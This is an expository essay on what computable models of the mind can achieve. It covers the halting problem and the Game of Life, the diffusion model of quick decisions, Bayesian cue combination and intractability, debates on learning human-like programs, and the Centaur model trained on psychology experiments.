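Halting tables are partial models because they cover only some of the cases. A model can also cover one aspect of a system completely and ignore the rest. For example, a box might have a green light and a red light. The green light switches between on and off every second. The red light is on during second *n* if program number *n* halts, and off if it doesn't.

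No program can predict everything the box does, because its predictions for the red light would solve the halting problem. But the green light has a computable model that is always exactly right, because the light is on in odd-numbered seconds and off in even-numbered ones. Grouping the box's states by the green light alone passes the earlier test, since the current group is enough to predict all later ones.

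This refutes the claim that no part of a non-computable system can have an accurate computable model. But the example is an easy case, because the two lights are independent. Suppose that the green light switches only in seconds when the red light is on. Anyone who watched the green light could then work out what the red light was doing, so no program could predict the green light either. The parts of a mind plainly affect one another, as when anxiety makes arithmetic harder. Whether there is a good model of one part alone therefore depends on how strongly the other parts affect it.

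Coin tosses have a computable aspect of a different kind. If someone could toss a fair coin forever, the sequence of heads and tails would almost certainly be non-computable. The chance that a sequence chosen in advance matches the first ten tosses is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that it matches all of them is zero. Since all programs can be numbered, we can add up these chances for every program's output, and the total is still zero. Similarly, Copeland points out in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that most decimals have so little pattern that no finite list of instructions could generate their digits.

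The statistics of the same coin are easy to compute. In a thousand tosses, the number of heads will be between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. A casino can run a business on forecasts like that, but they don't help a gambler predict the next toss.

### Computable rules whose long-run results are undecidable

The opposite can happen too, because some questions about a system have no computable answer even though every step the system takes is computable. The standard example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each of them live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), the next generation follows from two rules:

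- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and otherwise it dies.

In Conway's Game of Life, a row of three live cells becomes a column of three, then a row again, and repeats this forever. A five-cell pattern called a glider moves one square diagonally every four generations. A child could work out the next generation of any finite pattern on squared paper, and a laptop can compute the next thousand.

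Yet no program can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata* (2009) notes that the proof depends on patterns that disappear completely. Conway and others showed how to build patterns that imitate a computer and vanish if its program halts, so a general test for dying out would solve the halting problem.

Many other questions are undecidable in the same sense. *More Really is Different* (2008) cites Rice's theorem, which covers every question about how a program's outputs depend on its inputs, except those with the same answer for all programs. Undecidable questions also arise outside grids and tapes. The physicist Cris Moore showed how to embed Turing machines in smoothly moving mechanical systems, and *Topological entropy of Turing complete dynamics* (2024) describes how this made some questions about those systems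 undecidable.

The question is uncomputable only because it sets no limit on the number of generations or the size of the grid. A program can find out whether a pattern will die out within a thousand generations by running it. A ten-by-ten board has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or a little over 10³⁰, so the game must eventually repeat one. A program could in principle run until the first repeat and determine whether the cells ever die out. This might take a very long time, and *Playing Games with Algorithms* reports that the problem on bounded boards is as hard as any that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

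A complete computable model therefore does not answer every question about its target. Someone who knows all the rules of Life still can't answer some questions about it, but knowing the rule for the green light is enough to answer every question about that light.

### When a useful computable model exists

Whether a model is good enough depends on three choices: the range of cases it has to cover, the error its users can tolerate, and the time horizon, meaning how far ahead it has to predict. Write *F*(*x*, *t*) for what the system really does in case *x* at time *t*, and *M*(*x*, *t*) for what a program predicts. If *D* is the range, *ε* the tolerated error and *T* the horizon, the program is good enough when

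|*M*(*x*, *t*) − *F*(*x*, *t*)| ≤ *ε* for every *x* in *D* and every *t* up to *T*.

For a random process such as a coin, *F* can be a probability or an average instead of a single outcome.

The box of lights shows how the horizon can depend on the tolerated error. Suppose the green light still alternates, but shines at a brightness of 100 units when it is on, and one extra unit leaks into it whenever the red light is on. Its exact brightness is now non-computable. But a program that always adds half a unit for the leak will be wrong by only half a unit, however long the box runs. If a meter adds up the brightness second by second, the errors can add up too. If we tolerate an error of ten units in that total, the program is guaranteed to be good enough for only twenty seconds.

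Tolerating more error doesn't always help. If a program could predict *S*(*n*) to within a million steps for every *n*, adding a million to its predictions would give a computable upper bound on *S*(*n*), and no such bound exists. The only way to get a good model of the busy beaver numbers is to restrict the range of *n*.

If the range and the horizon are both finite, and time goes in steps, some program always meets the condition, because a program can store the answers in a table. This makes it too easy to show that a good model exists. A finite record of everything a person does in their life is computable whatever their mind is like, but nobody could write it down until the person was dead. To be useful, a model must also be one that people can find beforehand and have some reason to trust in cases they have not yet checked.

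None of this shows whether the mind is computable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands point out that every proof of undecidability relies on some form of infinity, such as an endless tape or unlimited precision, and that nobody has proved that anything in nature is undecidable. But Copeland argues that nothing we know rules out a brain that computes more than a Turing machine can.

The mathematics invalidates the common inference that if the mind as a whole is non-computable, computable models of it must be useless or inaccurate. It does not show that such models must be good. A mental capacity could be like the alternating green light, or like the one that switches only when the red light is on, and a psychologist cannot use a theorem about Turing machines to determine which. Someone who models how quickly people choose between two buttons has to find out by experiment which people and tasks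 the model works for, how large its errors are, and how long it stays accurate as people practise or get tired.

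## The diffusion model of quick decisions, used to measure

The diffusion model, also called the drift diffusion model, is psychologists' most widely used model of fast choices between two options. Roger Ratcliff introduced it in 1978 to explain how people perform in memory tests, but researchers now use it mostly for measurement. They give people a simple task, such as judging whether a string of letters is a word, and record the answers and response times. They then use the model to estimate how good each person is at the task and how cautious they are.

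### How the model works

In the model, a person decides by keeping a running total of noisy evidence.

1. The total starts at zero, which favours neither answer.
2. It moves towards the correct answer at an average rate *v*, called the drift rate, while random noise of strength *s* pushes it up and down.
3. If the total reaches +*a*, the person gives the correct answer. If it reaches −*a* first, they give the wrong one.
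4. The response time is the time the total took to reach a boundary, plus a "non-decision time" for seeing the stimulus and moving a finger.

A short computer program can simulate this. If *v* and *s* are both 1 and the program updates the total every hundredth of a second, each update adds 0.01 for the drift and a random number, positive or negative, with a typical size of 0.1. The noise in one update is therefore typically ten times larger than the drift. Over a whole second, the drift adds 1, while the noise partly cancels and typically also comes to about 1 in size. A person who waits for a larger total therefore makes fewer mistakes.

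As with a coin, nobody can use the model to predict a particular response, but the averages are easy to compute. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas equivalent to these:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*/*s*²)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When the evidence is strong, tanh is close to 1, and the mean decision time is roughly *a*/*v*, the distance to the boundary divided by the speed. With no evidence, accuracy is 50%, and random variation alone carries the total to a boundary in *a*²/*s*² seconds on average.

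Doubling *v*, *a* and *s* together changes none of these predictions, so researchers have to fix one of the three, usually *s*. With *s* set to 1, three people might look like this:

| Drift rate *v* | Boundary *a* | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 seconds |
| 1.5 | 1 | 95% | 0.60 seconds |

The people in the first two rows are equally able, but the second is more cautious, and so slower and more accurate. The third is no more cautious than the first but gets better evidence, and so is faster and more accurate.

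### Why averages alone are misleading

Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, imagine two men, aged 73 and 22, who judge whether strings of letters are words. The younger man is much quicker, and the older one is right slightly more often. The younger man might be better at the task, or the older one might be more careful or just slower at pressing buttons. We can't tell which from average speed and average accuracy taken separately.

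If the model's assumptions hold, its parameters can be estimated separately because they affect the data in different ways. Suppose someone is right 88% of the time and takes 1.06 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58 seconds. With *s* fixed at 1, the accuracy formula gives *va* = 1. Srivastava and colleagues' formula for the variance of decision times then reduces to about 0.34/*v*⁴. The observed variance is 0.58², or about 0.34, so *v* and *a* are both 1. The model's mean decision time is then 0.76 seconds, which leaves 0.30 seconds of non-decision time for seeing and moving. This shortcut works if non-decision time is the same on every trial, because a constant delay doesn't affect the spread. More elaborate methods fit the whole distribution of response times.

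### Does thinking slow down with age?

Average response times in simple tasks get longer from about the age of 20, and psychologists have often taken this as evidence that thinking slows down from then on. Von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022), in *Mental speed across the life-span*, tested this with the diffusion model. Their data came from Project Implicit, an online project where people take a test of implicit racial bias. In each trial, they quickly press one of two keys to sort a word or picture into a category. The sample had 1,185,882 people aged 10 to 80, according to Women's Brain Health's *Brains do not slow down until after age of 60, study finds*. Standard fitting methods would have taken well over a year, so the team used specialised neural networks to estimate the parameters.

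Response times got longer from about age 20, but the drift rate rose until about 30, stayed high through middle age, and fell noticeably only after about 60. Caution increased from about 20, and non-decision time from about 15. In this analysis, a typical 50-year-old is slower than a typical 20-year-old because they want more evidence before deciding and take longer to see the stimulus and press the key. People of the same age also differed greatly.

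The study compared people of different ages and did not follow anyone over time, so some of the differences could come from generation rather than age. It also used only one task, and Madden, an outside researcher quoted in Medical Xpress (2022), wanted to see a variety. Another outside researcher, Boustani, noted that the study could not separate normal ageing after 60 from the early effects of Alzheimer's disease.

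Studies with other tasks have found mixed effects of age on the drift rate. *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort* (Sanches, Cryns and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kelber and colleagues of 1,800 people aged 21 to 80, whose drift rates fell with age in a task with conflicting information. In the paper's own study of healthy people aged 53 to 95, older people had slightly lower drift rates when recognising emotions in faces (a correlation of −0.19) and in a memory task (−0.18), but there was no clear change with age when people chose between money now and more money later. Non-decision time rose with age in all three tasks, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.39.

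There is therefore fairly good evidence that older people are slower partly for reasons other than having worse information to decide on. Whether the drift rate holds steady until 60 seems to depend on the task.

### A blinded test of the model

These conclusions assume that the parameters measure ability and caution. Dutilh and colleagues tested this on data from an experiment in which they varied both. Twenty psychology students in Basel judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, in 18 blocks of 156 trials. The experimenters varied the difficulty by making either 10% or 20% of the dots move together. They varied the students' caution by asking for either speed or accuracy, and tried to create a bias by making one direction twice as common in some blocks.

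Dutilh and colleagues used the results to put together 14 data sets, each with two conditions, and sent them to 17 teams of specialists without revealing what they had changed. For each data set, the teams had to say whether ease, caution, bias and non-decision time differed between the conditions, and in which direction.

No two teams used the same method. On average they were right 71% of the time. Answering "no difference" every time would have scored 52%, since that was the right answer to 29 of the 56 questions. The best score, 84%, came from a method closely related to the shortcut above. Two teams used rules of thumb about speed and accuracy instead of fitting a model, and scored 77% and 70%. Their rules came from years of experience with such models, so this doesn't show that psychologists could have managed without the models, but it does suggest that elaborate fitting adds little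 in simple experiments.

Some of the errors came from failures in the experiment. Most teams missed the bias in three data sets, probably because the students had shown no bias when they were trying to be accurate.

Other errors came from the model. When the experimenters asked for accuracy, teams that used the diffusion model often reported a longer non-decision time as well as more caution, although the experimenters had not tried to change non-decision time. If we ignore the questions about non-decision time, almost all the diffusion analyses were more than 80% correct, and one reached 93%. Dutilh and colleagues chose that comparison after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the original scores. Confusing caution with non-decision time is also a problem for the ageing study, because some of the apparent increase in older people's non-decision time could be caution. It is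 less of a problem for that study's main finding, which was about the drift rate.

### Different models that fit the same data

Five of the teams used a rival model, the linear ballistic accumulator. In this model, each answer has its own total, which climbs in a straight line during a trial at a rate that varies from one trial to the next. The first of the two totals to reach a threshold determines the answer. When the experimenters asked for accuracy, these teams tended to conclude that the task had become easier. They scored 66% on average, compared with 73% or 74% for teams using the two main versions of the diffusion model.

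The diffusion model's apparent win depends on what the instructions did to the students. People who are trying to be accurate may also concentrate harder, which would give them better evidence. When Dutilh and colleagues rescored 11 of the data sets on that assumption, the rival scored 76%, almost level with the diffusion models. But careful people may instead take longer to make the movement, perhaps because they check which button they are about to press. On that assumption, the simpler diffusion model scored 83% and the rival 56%. Outside evidence supports both assumptions, so the contest did not settle which model is the better instrument.

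*The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed* (Weigard, Molloy and colleagues, 2026) tests what the drift rate measures by fitting both the diffusion model and its rival, the racing model, to data from more than 9,000 children aged 9 and 10, more than 1,000 young adults, and 226 people online. The racing model has one rate for the correct answer and another for the wrong one. Someone with rates of 5 and 3 gathers evidence faster overall than someone with rates of 3 and 1, but the gap between the two rates is 2 in both cases.

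The drift rate correlated strongly with the gap (0.59 to 0.89) and only weakly with overall speed (0.14 to 0.35). In a demanding memory task, the gap explained about 20% of the differences in people's general cognitive scores, while overall speed explained less than 1%. Weigard and colleagues concluded that the drift rate mainly reflects how efficiently people separate relevant information from irrelevant information, and that psychologists should stop equating it with processing speed. If they are right, the ageing study's term "mental speed" is misleading, and its finding is better described as efficiency that lasts until about 60. They also warn that the two models could agree because both are wrong in similar ways.

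The drift rate is fairly stable. In *Moving beyond button presses to enhance the reliability of congruency tasks* (2025), Rappaport and colleagues gave 381 people a task in which the arrows around a target arrow could point the same way as the target or the opposite way. When they pointed the same way, drift rates estimated from separate halves of the trials agreed well, with a reliability of 0.84 out of 1. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026), drift rates from five tasks formed a single factor that correlated with every other ability in the analysis. The same pattern appeared when people retook the tests. These results make the drift rate useful for comparing people, but they can't determine whether to call it speed, efficiency or attention.

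### What the model leaves out

The model does not represent what a decision is about. A drift rate of 1 could describe a person judging dots or recognising a word, and similar equations describe insect colonies choosing a nest. A psychologist can therefore compare caution across very different tasks, but cannot use the model to explain why one word is easier to recognise than another. The psychologist estimates the drift rate from the responses and needs a separate theory of reading or vision to explain it.

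The basic version also uses the same drift rate and boundaries on every trial, even though people improve with practice and get tired. It predicts that errors take as long as correct answers, which is often false. Ratcliff accounted for slow errors by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial. Most errors then happen on trials with weak evidence, which also tend to be slow. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, adds that researchers know much less about how to extend the model to choices with more than two options.

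The model is also harder to apply to long deliberation. In Sanches and colleagues' study, people took 6.9 seconds on average to identify an emotion, and the model assigned 3.7 seconds of that to non-decision time. Nobody needs that long to see a face and press a key, so people probably spent some of that time on thought that the model did not count as part of the decision. A person who spends a week choosing a job also looks for new information and changes their mind about what matters, and a single total with a constant drift describes neither. These problems don't make the model inadequate for measuring caution in quick choices, but a good fit there is weak evidence that it would describe slower ones.

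### Do single neurons ramp or step?

The model describes behaviour, but neuroscientists have also looked for the running total in the brain. Michael Shadlen and colleagues recorded neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region involved in eye movements, while monkeys judged which way dots were moving. Average activity rose faster when more of the dots moved together, and it reached the same level just before each decision. This looked very much like evidence drifting towards a boundary.

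However, an average over many trials can hide what happens on each one. If ten people each switch on a lamp at a different moment, the average brightness rises gradually, although each lamp comes on instantly. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) tested whether neurons behave like the lamps by fitting two models to the activity of 40 neurons. In one model, a neuron's firing rate ramped gradually on each trial, and in the other it stepped once, up or down, at a random time. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better and predicted the variability of their firing more accurately.

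Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) replied in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"* that this conclusion relied on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were gathering evidence, and that the stepping model explained existing data less well than models of gradual accumulation.

Better electrodes later let researchers record many neurons at once and study a single decision without averaging over trials. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded 54 to 203 neurons at a time in two monkeys. They combined the neurons' activity into one number and found that on individual trials it wandered as the diffusion model predicts, with trials spreading further apart over time. A program that predicted the monkeys' choices from the recordings did about as well as one that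 used simulated data from a diffusion model.

This is good evidence for a drifting total in the group of neurons. It doesn't show that each neuron ramps, because a group can ramp while its members step at different times, as Latimer and colleagues had themselves pointed out. In Marr's terms, the procedure could be right whichever way the hardware works. A psychologist comparing the caution of two groups of people can leave the dispute to neuroscientists, but no one can infer what a single neuron is doing from a good fit to response times.

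## Bayesian models of perception, used to explain why, and the problem of intractability

The diffusion model can measure how cautious someone is, but it doesn't explain why people weigh evidence as they do. Researchers often use Bayesian models to explain this. The models are named after Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. A Bayesian model of perception treats what people see and feel as a guess about the world from unreliable evidence, and researchers use it to work out the best possible guess. If people's answers come close to that guess, the model gives a reason for them, because they are good answers for anyone with the same evidence and aim.

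### Combining sight and touch

Suppose someone looks at a ridge while holding it between finger and thumb. They would judge it to be 52 mm high by sight alone and 57 mm by touch alone. The standard deviation (a typical error) of their judgements is 1 mm by sight and 2 mm by touch.

The person could take a weighted average, with weight *w* on sight and 1 − *w* on touch. If the two errors are independent and neither sense is too high or too low on average, the variance of the result (the square of its standard deviation) is

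*w*²*σ*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*₂²

where *σ*₁ is the standard deviation for sight and *σ*₂ the one for touch. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

*w* = *σ*₂² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

In this example *w* is 4/5, or 0.8.

| Weight on sight | Combined estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (touch only) | 57 mm | 2.00 mm |
| 0.5 | 54.5 mm | 1.12 mm |
| 0.8 | 53 mm | 0.89 mm |
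| 1 (sight only) | 52 mm | 1.00 mm |

A simple average of sight and touch is worse than ignoring touch, but giving touch a small weight is better than either. The best weights are proportional to reliability, defined as 1 divided by the variance. Sight has a reliability of 1 and touch has 0.25, so sight should get four times the weight of touch.

Bayes' rule leads to the same answer. For each sense, a bell-shaped curve shows how well each possible height fits the evidence. Multiplying the two curves gives a third, which peaks at 53 mm. If the person has expectations about ridges, the modeller multiplies in another curve, called the prior. For someone who expects heights of about 55 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the best estimate moves to 53.3 mm.

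A second sense increases precision, and Ernst (2006) points out that it can also stand in for the first when information from the first is missing or poor.

### How closely people matched the prediction

In 2002 the vision scientists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way. Four people who didn't know the purpose of the experiment judged the height of ridges about 55 mm high. They saw a three-dimensional image of the ridge in a mirror, which hid their right hand. Under the mirror, two motorised devices pushed back against their finger and thumb to simulate a solid ridge. This let the experimenters make the height people saw different from the height they felt.

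The experimenters first measured each sense separately. In each trial, people saw or felt two ridges for a second each and chose the taller. The experimenters made the image less reliable by scattering its dots in depth, at four levels of noise. People could reliably detect a height difference of about 8.5% by touch, 4% by sight with the clearest image, and 20% by sight with the noisiest. These thresholds determine the weight the rule gives to sight, about 82% for the clearest image and 15% for the noisiest, so the modeller has nothing left to adjust.

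When people used both senses, the height they saw and the height they felt differed by up to 6 mm, but none of them noticed. They relied mostly on sight when the image was clear and mostly on touch when it was very noisy, and the weights they gave each sense were close to the predicted ones. The noise changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so they must have adjusted the weights within the second they had with each ridge.

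Weights that match the prediction would be only weak evidence that people combine the senses. In the earlier example, someone who used only sight on 80% of trials and only touch on the rest would also average 53 mm, but the standard deviation of their answers would be about 2.4 mm instead of 0.89 mm. Ernst and Banks therefore also checked people's precision, which was close to the prediction.

Four people is a small sample, but Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) cite a second experiment that also found "nearly optimal combination". In both experiments, what people saw and felt was in the same place. Someone who is looking at one object and holding another should not average what they see and feel. Ernst and Banks used only small conflicts between sight and touch, and thought that people might disregard one of the senses if the conflicts were larger.

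### Explaining why without explaining how

Earlier experiments had given results that were hard to reconcile. When people held a square while looking at it through a distorting lens, they perceived a rectangle, apparently relying on sight rather than touch. But when they judged how rough a surface was, they relied on the two senses about equally. The reliability rule can explain both results if sight is much more precise than touch for shape, but not for roughness. It also predicts that people will rely more on touch in poor light, which could not be predicted from a list of the weights people had used in past experiments.

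In Marr's terms, the rule describes the problem but leaves the procedure open, because different mechanisms could produce the same answers. Ernst and Banks suggested one in which different neurons respond most strongly to different heights. If the brain multiplies the pattern of activity from vision by the pattern from touch, a sharply peaked pattern counts for more than a blurred one, so the brain would never need to calculate a variance.

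The explanation also depends on the person's aim. Keeping errors small is sensible when judging a ridge, but someone about to jump a ditch should prefer to overestimate its width.

### Computable problems that take too long

Combining two senses takes only a few multiplications, and combining sixty independent readings of a height would take about sixty. Other Bayesian models need far more computation. To make sense of a photograph, a person must work out where the light comes from, which objects are in the scene and which hide others. Each of these affects the rest. Modellers represent such problems with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts affect the probabilities of others.

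The most direct way to find the probability of one fact is to add up the probabilities of every combination of the others. Sixty yes-or-no facts have 2⁶⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 37 years, and with seventy facts it would need about 37,000. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more facts in the same time. The problem is computable, unlike the halting problem, but intractable by this method.

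Some networks allow much faster methods. If the sixty facts form twelve unconnected groups of five, each group has only 32 combinations, so there are 384 to check. But the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general.

Suppose a host has to seat sixty guests at three large tables, and certain pairs of guests refuse to share a table. Checking a proposed plan takes a few minutes, but there are 3⁶⁰ possible plans, or about 4 × 10²⁸. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube, which for sixty guests is 216,000.

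Cooper's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network in which a particular fact has a probability above zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could quickly calculate probabilities in every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

Approximate answers can also be hard to compute. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed margin of error smaller than 50 percentage points for every network and any evidence. A margin of 50 points requires no computation, because always answering "50%" achieves it.

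Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported in June that researchers did not have even "a viable approach" to settling it. Even if the conjecture is true, many cases of an NP-hard problem are easy.

### Must a model of the mind be tractable?

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued in 2008 that a theory of what minds compute should be limited to tractable problems, a view known as the tractable cognition thesis. According to *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, the main reason for this view is that people have limited resources and can only have abilities that those resources allow them to use in a realistic time.

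The thesis matters for models that explain why, because their builders usually leave the procedure unspecified. If a problem is intractable, every procedure for solving it is too slow in some cases, so leaving the procedure unspecified does not answer the objection. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, add that the requirement applies to the mind under study and not to the scientists. A psychologist may need a month on a large computer to work out what a model predicts, but that doesn't by itself show that a brain could not do what the model describes.

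A modeller can restrict an intractable theory instead of abandoning it. For example, people might do exact Bayesian inference only when the facts form small groups, as in the network with 384 combinations. Psychologists can test this more specific theory by checking whether people do worse as the groups get larger. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend looking for the smallest change that makes a theory tractable while keeping its main idea.

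Psychologists can also avoid the problem of intractability by claiming less. They can use the ideal Bayesian answer as a benchmark, much as engineers compare real engines with a theoretical maximum efficiency that no engine reaches. The thesis is no objection to this use, because psychologists can use the benchmark without claiming that people compute the ideal answer.

### The best use of limited time

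The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths accept that people can't carry out ideal Bayesian reasoning. In resource-rational analysis, which they set out in 2020, the modeller looks for the procedure that gives the best results after subtracting a penalty for the mental resources it uses.

For example, suppose that a person estimates something by imagining cases and averaging them. If a single case is typically wrong by 10 units, the average of *n* independent cases has an expected squared error of 100/*n*. If each case also costs one point of time and effort, the total cost is

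100/*n* + *n*

This total is lowest, at 20, when the person imagines ten cases. A hundred cases would give a more accurate estimate, but the total would rise to 101. If each case added 25 points, the best number of cases would be two. A rough answer can therefore be sensible when thinking takes a lot of time or effort. Lieder and Griffiths use this kind of reasoning to explain why people who start from an arbitrary number often adjust their estimates too little. Each adjustment takes time, so stopping early can be the better choice.

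This makes the ideal more realistic, but it doesn't remove the problem of intractability. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argued in 2011 that approximation doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because approximating to a guaranteed accuracy can be intractable too. A modeller can give up the guarantee, but must then show which problems the quick procedure handles well.

Finding the best procedure may also be hard. As *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* notes, choosing a rational action is already intractable in some cases, and a person who also had to choose the best way of choosing would have even more to work out. Evolution and practice may have done much of that search in advance, but this gives more support to the claim that people use good procedures than to the claim that they use the best ones.

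### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

A modeller can adjust the penalty for thinking in a resource-rational model, and Bayesian models already had other adjustable parts. In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis complained that many Bayesian models were "just-so stories". They argued that modellers often chose their assumptions after seeing the data, so almost any behaviour could be made to look optimal, and that non-Bayesian models often performed just as well.

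The ridge example shows how easy this is. The best estimate was 53 mm, but suppose that a person's answers average 54 mm. A modeller could make 54 mm the best estimate by saying that the person expected ridges of about 59 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If the answers had averaged 50 mm, the modeller could have changed the expected height to 35 mm. Neither explanation is worth much if nobody has measured the person's expectations.

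Griffiths and colleagues replied that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building models, and that researchers can test the individual models. That is true, but a test means little if the modeller can repair every failure with a new prior. Ernst and Banks ran a much better test because they measured the reliability of each sense separately. A modeller can similarly measure people's expectations in one task and use them as the prior when predicting behaviour in another.

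### Is it intractable to learn a human-like program from data?

A model may also be hard to find, even if it would run quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that human thinking is a computation, so a program for it exists. They then ask whether an engineer could find that program by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples.

Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has perfect examples of situations paired with human behaviour, as well as every learning method that anyone will ever invent. She needs a program, no larger than a given size, that does slightly better than chance, and she doesn't have to find one every time she tries. If two out of ten possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, random choice succeeds 20% of the time, and 21% would be more than enough.

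The proof that this is intractable relies on a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. It concerns a source that produces strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Hirahara showed that finding out which is the case is intractable. van Rooij and colleagues argue as follows:

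1. Suppose that a fast learning method could always do what Dr. Ingenia needs.
2. Give it labelled strings from Hirahara's source in place of situations and behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new strings, and repeat the process enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If the best program beats chance, the labels are predictable. If none does, they are not.
5. This would be a fast solution to Hirahara's problem, so no such learning method exists.

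van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys" that look human-like only in undemanding tests. They extend this to large capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that working piece by piece would not help, because if researchers could quickly model all the parts and quickly join them together, they would have a fast way to model the whole.

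That last argument does not count against a partial model that nobody intends to combine with others. Ernst and Banks's rule is useful whether or not anyone can join it to a model of memory. van Rooij and colleagues also defend computable models as theoretical tools, which let researchers, for example, simulate damage to a network or check whether a proposed mechanism could produce a certain effect. They object to what they call "makeism", the belief that building a mind would be enough to explain it.

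### What is wrong with the proof

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy accepts that some sources of data are impossible to learn from quickly, but denies that anyone has shown human behaviour to be one of them. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the second step replaces human behaviour with an arbitrary source of labelled strings. A method that learns from people might fail on those strings, in which case the contradiction would disappear.

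The same reasoning would also "prove" that no program can learn to sort images into dark and bright ones, which is plainly easy. Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. For example, a program that learns to predict chess moves can use the rules of chess, and some learning methods suit particular kinds of data especially well. These objections seem to refute the proof as it stands, though not its conclusion.

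One possible repair is to point out that people can follow algorithms, including cryptographic ones whose results look random to anyone without the key, so some human behaviour would be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such algorithms, and that a program could learn much more easily if its data included the written steps. If the data leave out a secret key, the program would fail, but this isn't very interesting because another person couldn't predict the result either.

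*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) repeats the claim of intractability and criticises AI researchers for mistaking their programs for theories of the mind. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) restates the objection and adds an argument about evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with language, so if producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something extraordinarily unlikely happened.

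A third possibility is that the general problem is hard but the case evolution faced was not. Evolution's success also doesn't show that a program can learn human behaviour from samples, because evolution didn't have to. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Researchers have to train a program on what people did in some experiments and test it on other experiments to find out how much it can learn.

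## Centaur, a model meant to predict behaviour in any experiment

The diffusion model predicts how quickly people press a button, and the reliability rule predicts how they combine sight and touch, but neither helps with the other task. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell complained that psychology had plenty of small models like these and no theory that joined them. Researchers would discover an effect, argue over an either/or question about it, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once, and then move on to the next effect. Newell compared this to playing twenty questions with nature, and thought nobody could win that way. In a 1990 book he called for unified theories of cognition, in which one set of mechanisms would explain the results of many different experiments.

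Some psychologists answered by writing programs called cognitive architectures. One of the best known is ACT-R, by John Anderson and colleagues. It has separate parts for seeing, remembering, keeping track of a goal and moving the hands, and if-then rules connect them. To model someone adding 3 and 4, a researcher writes one rule that retrieves the sum from memory and another that types the answer. The rules differ from task to task, but the memory works the same way. In the standard version, the time needed to retrieve a fact that someone has used only once grows with the square root of the time since they used it, so a fact used four hours ago takes twice as long to retrieve as one used an hour ago.

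### Training a language model on experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues took up Newell's goal but started from data instead of mechanisms. They took Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta had trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and trained it further on records of what people did in psychological experiments. They presented the result, Centaur, as a model that can predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They did not claim to have modelled everything about the mind, and in a 2024 draft, *Centaur*, they acknowledged that no existing model captures "the human mind in its entirety".

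The records form a collection called Psych-101, which covers 160 experiments, 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices. The team turned each person's whole session into text. In a gambling task, for example, the text begins with the instructions, then lists each choice and its result, such as pressing C and losing eight points. Given the text so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each key the person might press next. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, and most of the people come from rich Western countries. Experiments that depend on pictures or sounds are hard to put into words, so the collection has fewer of them.

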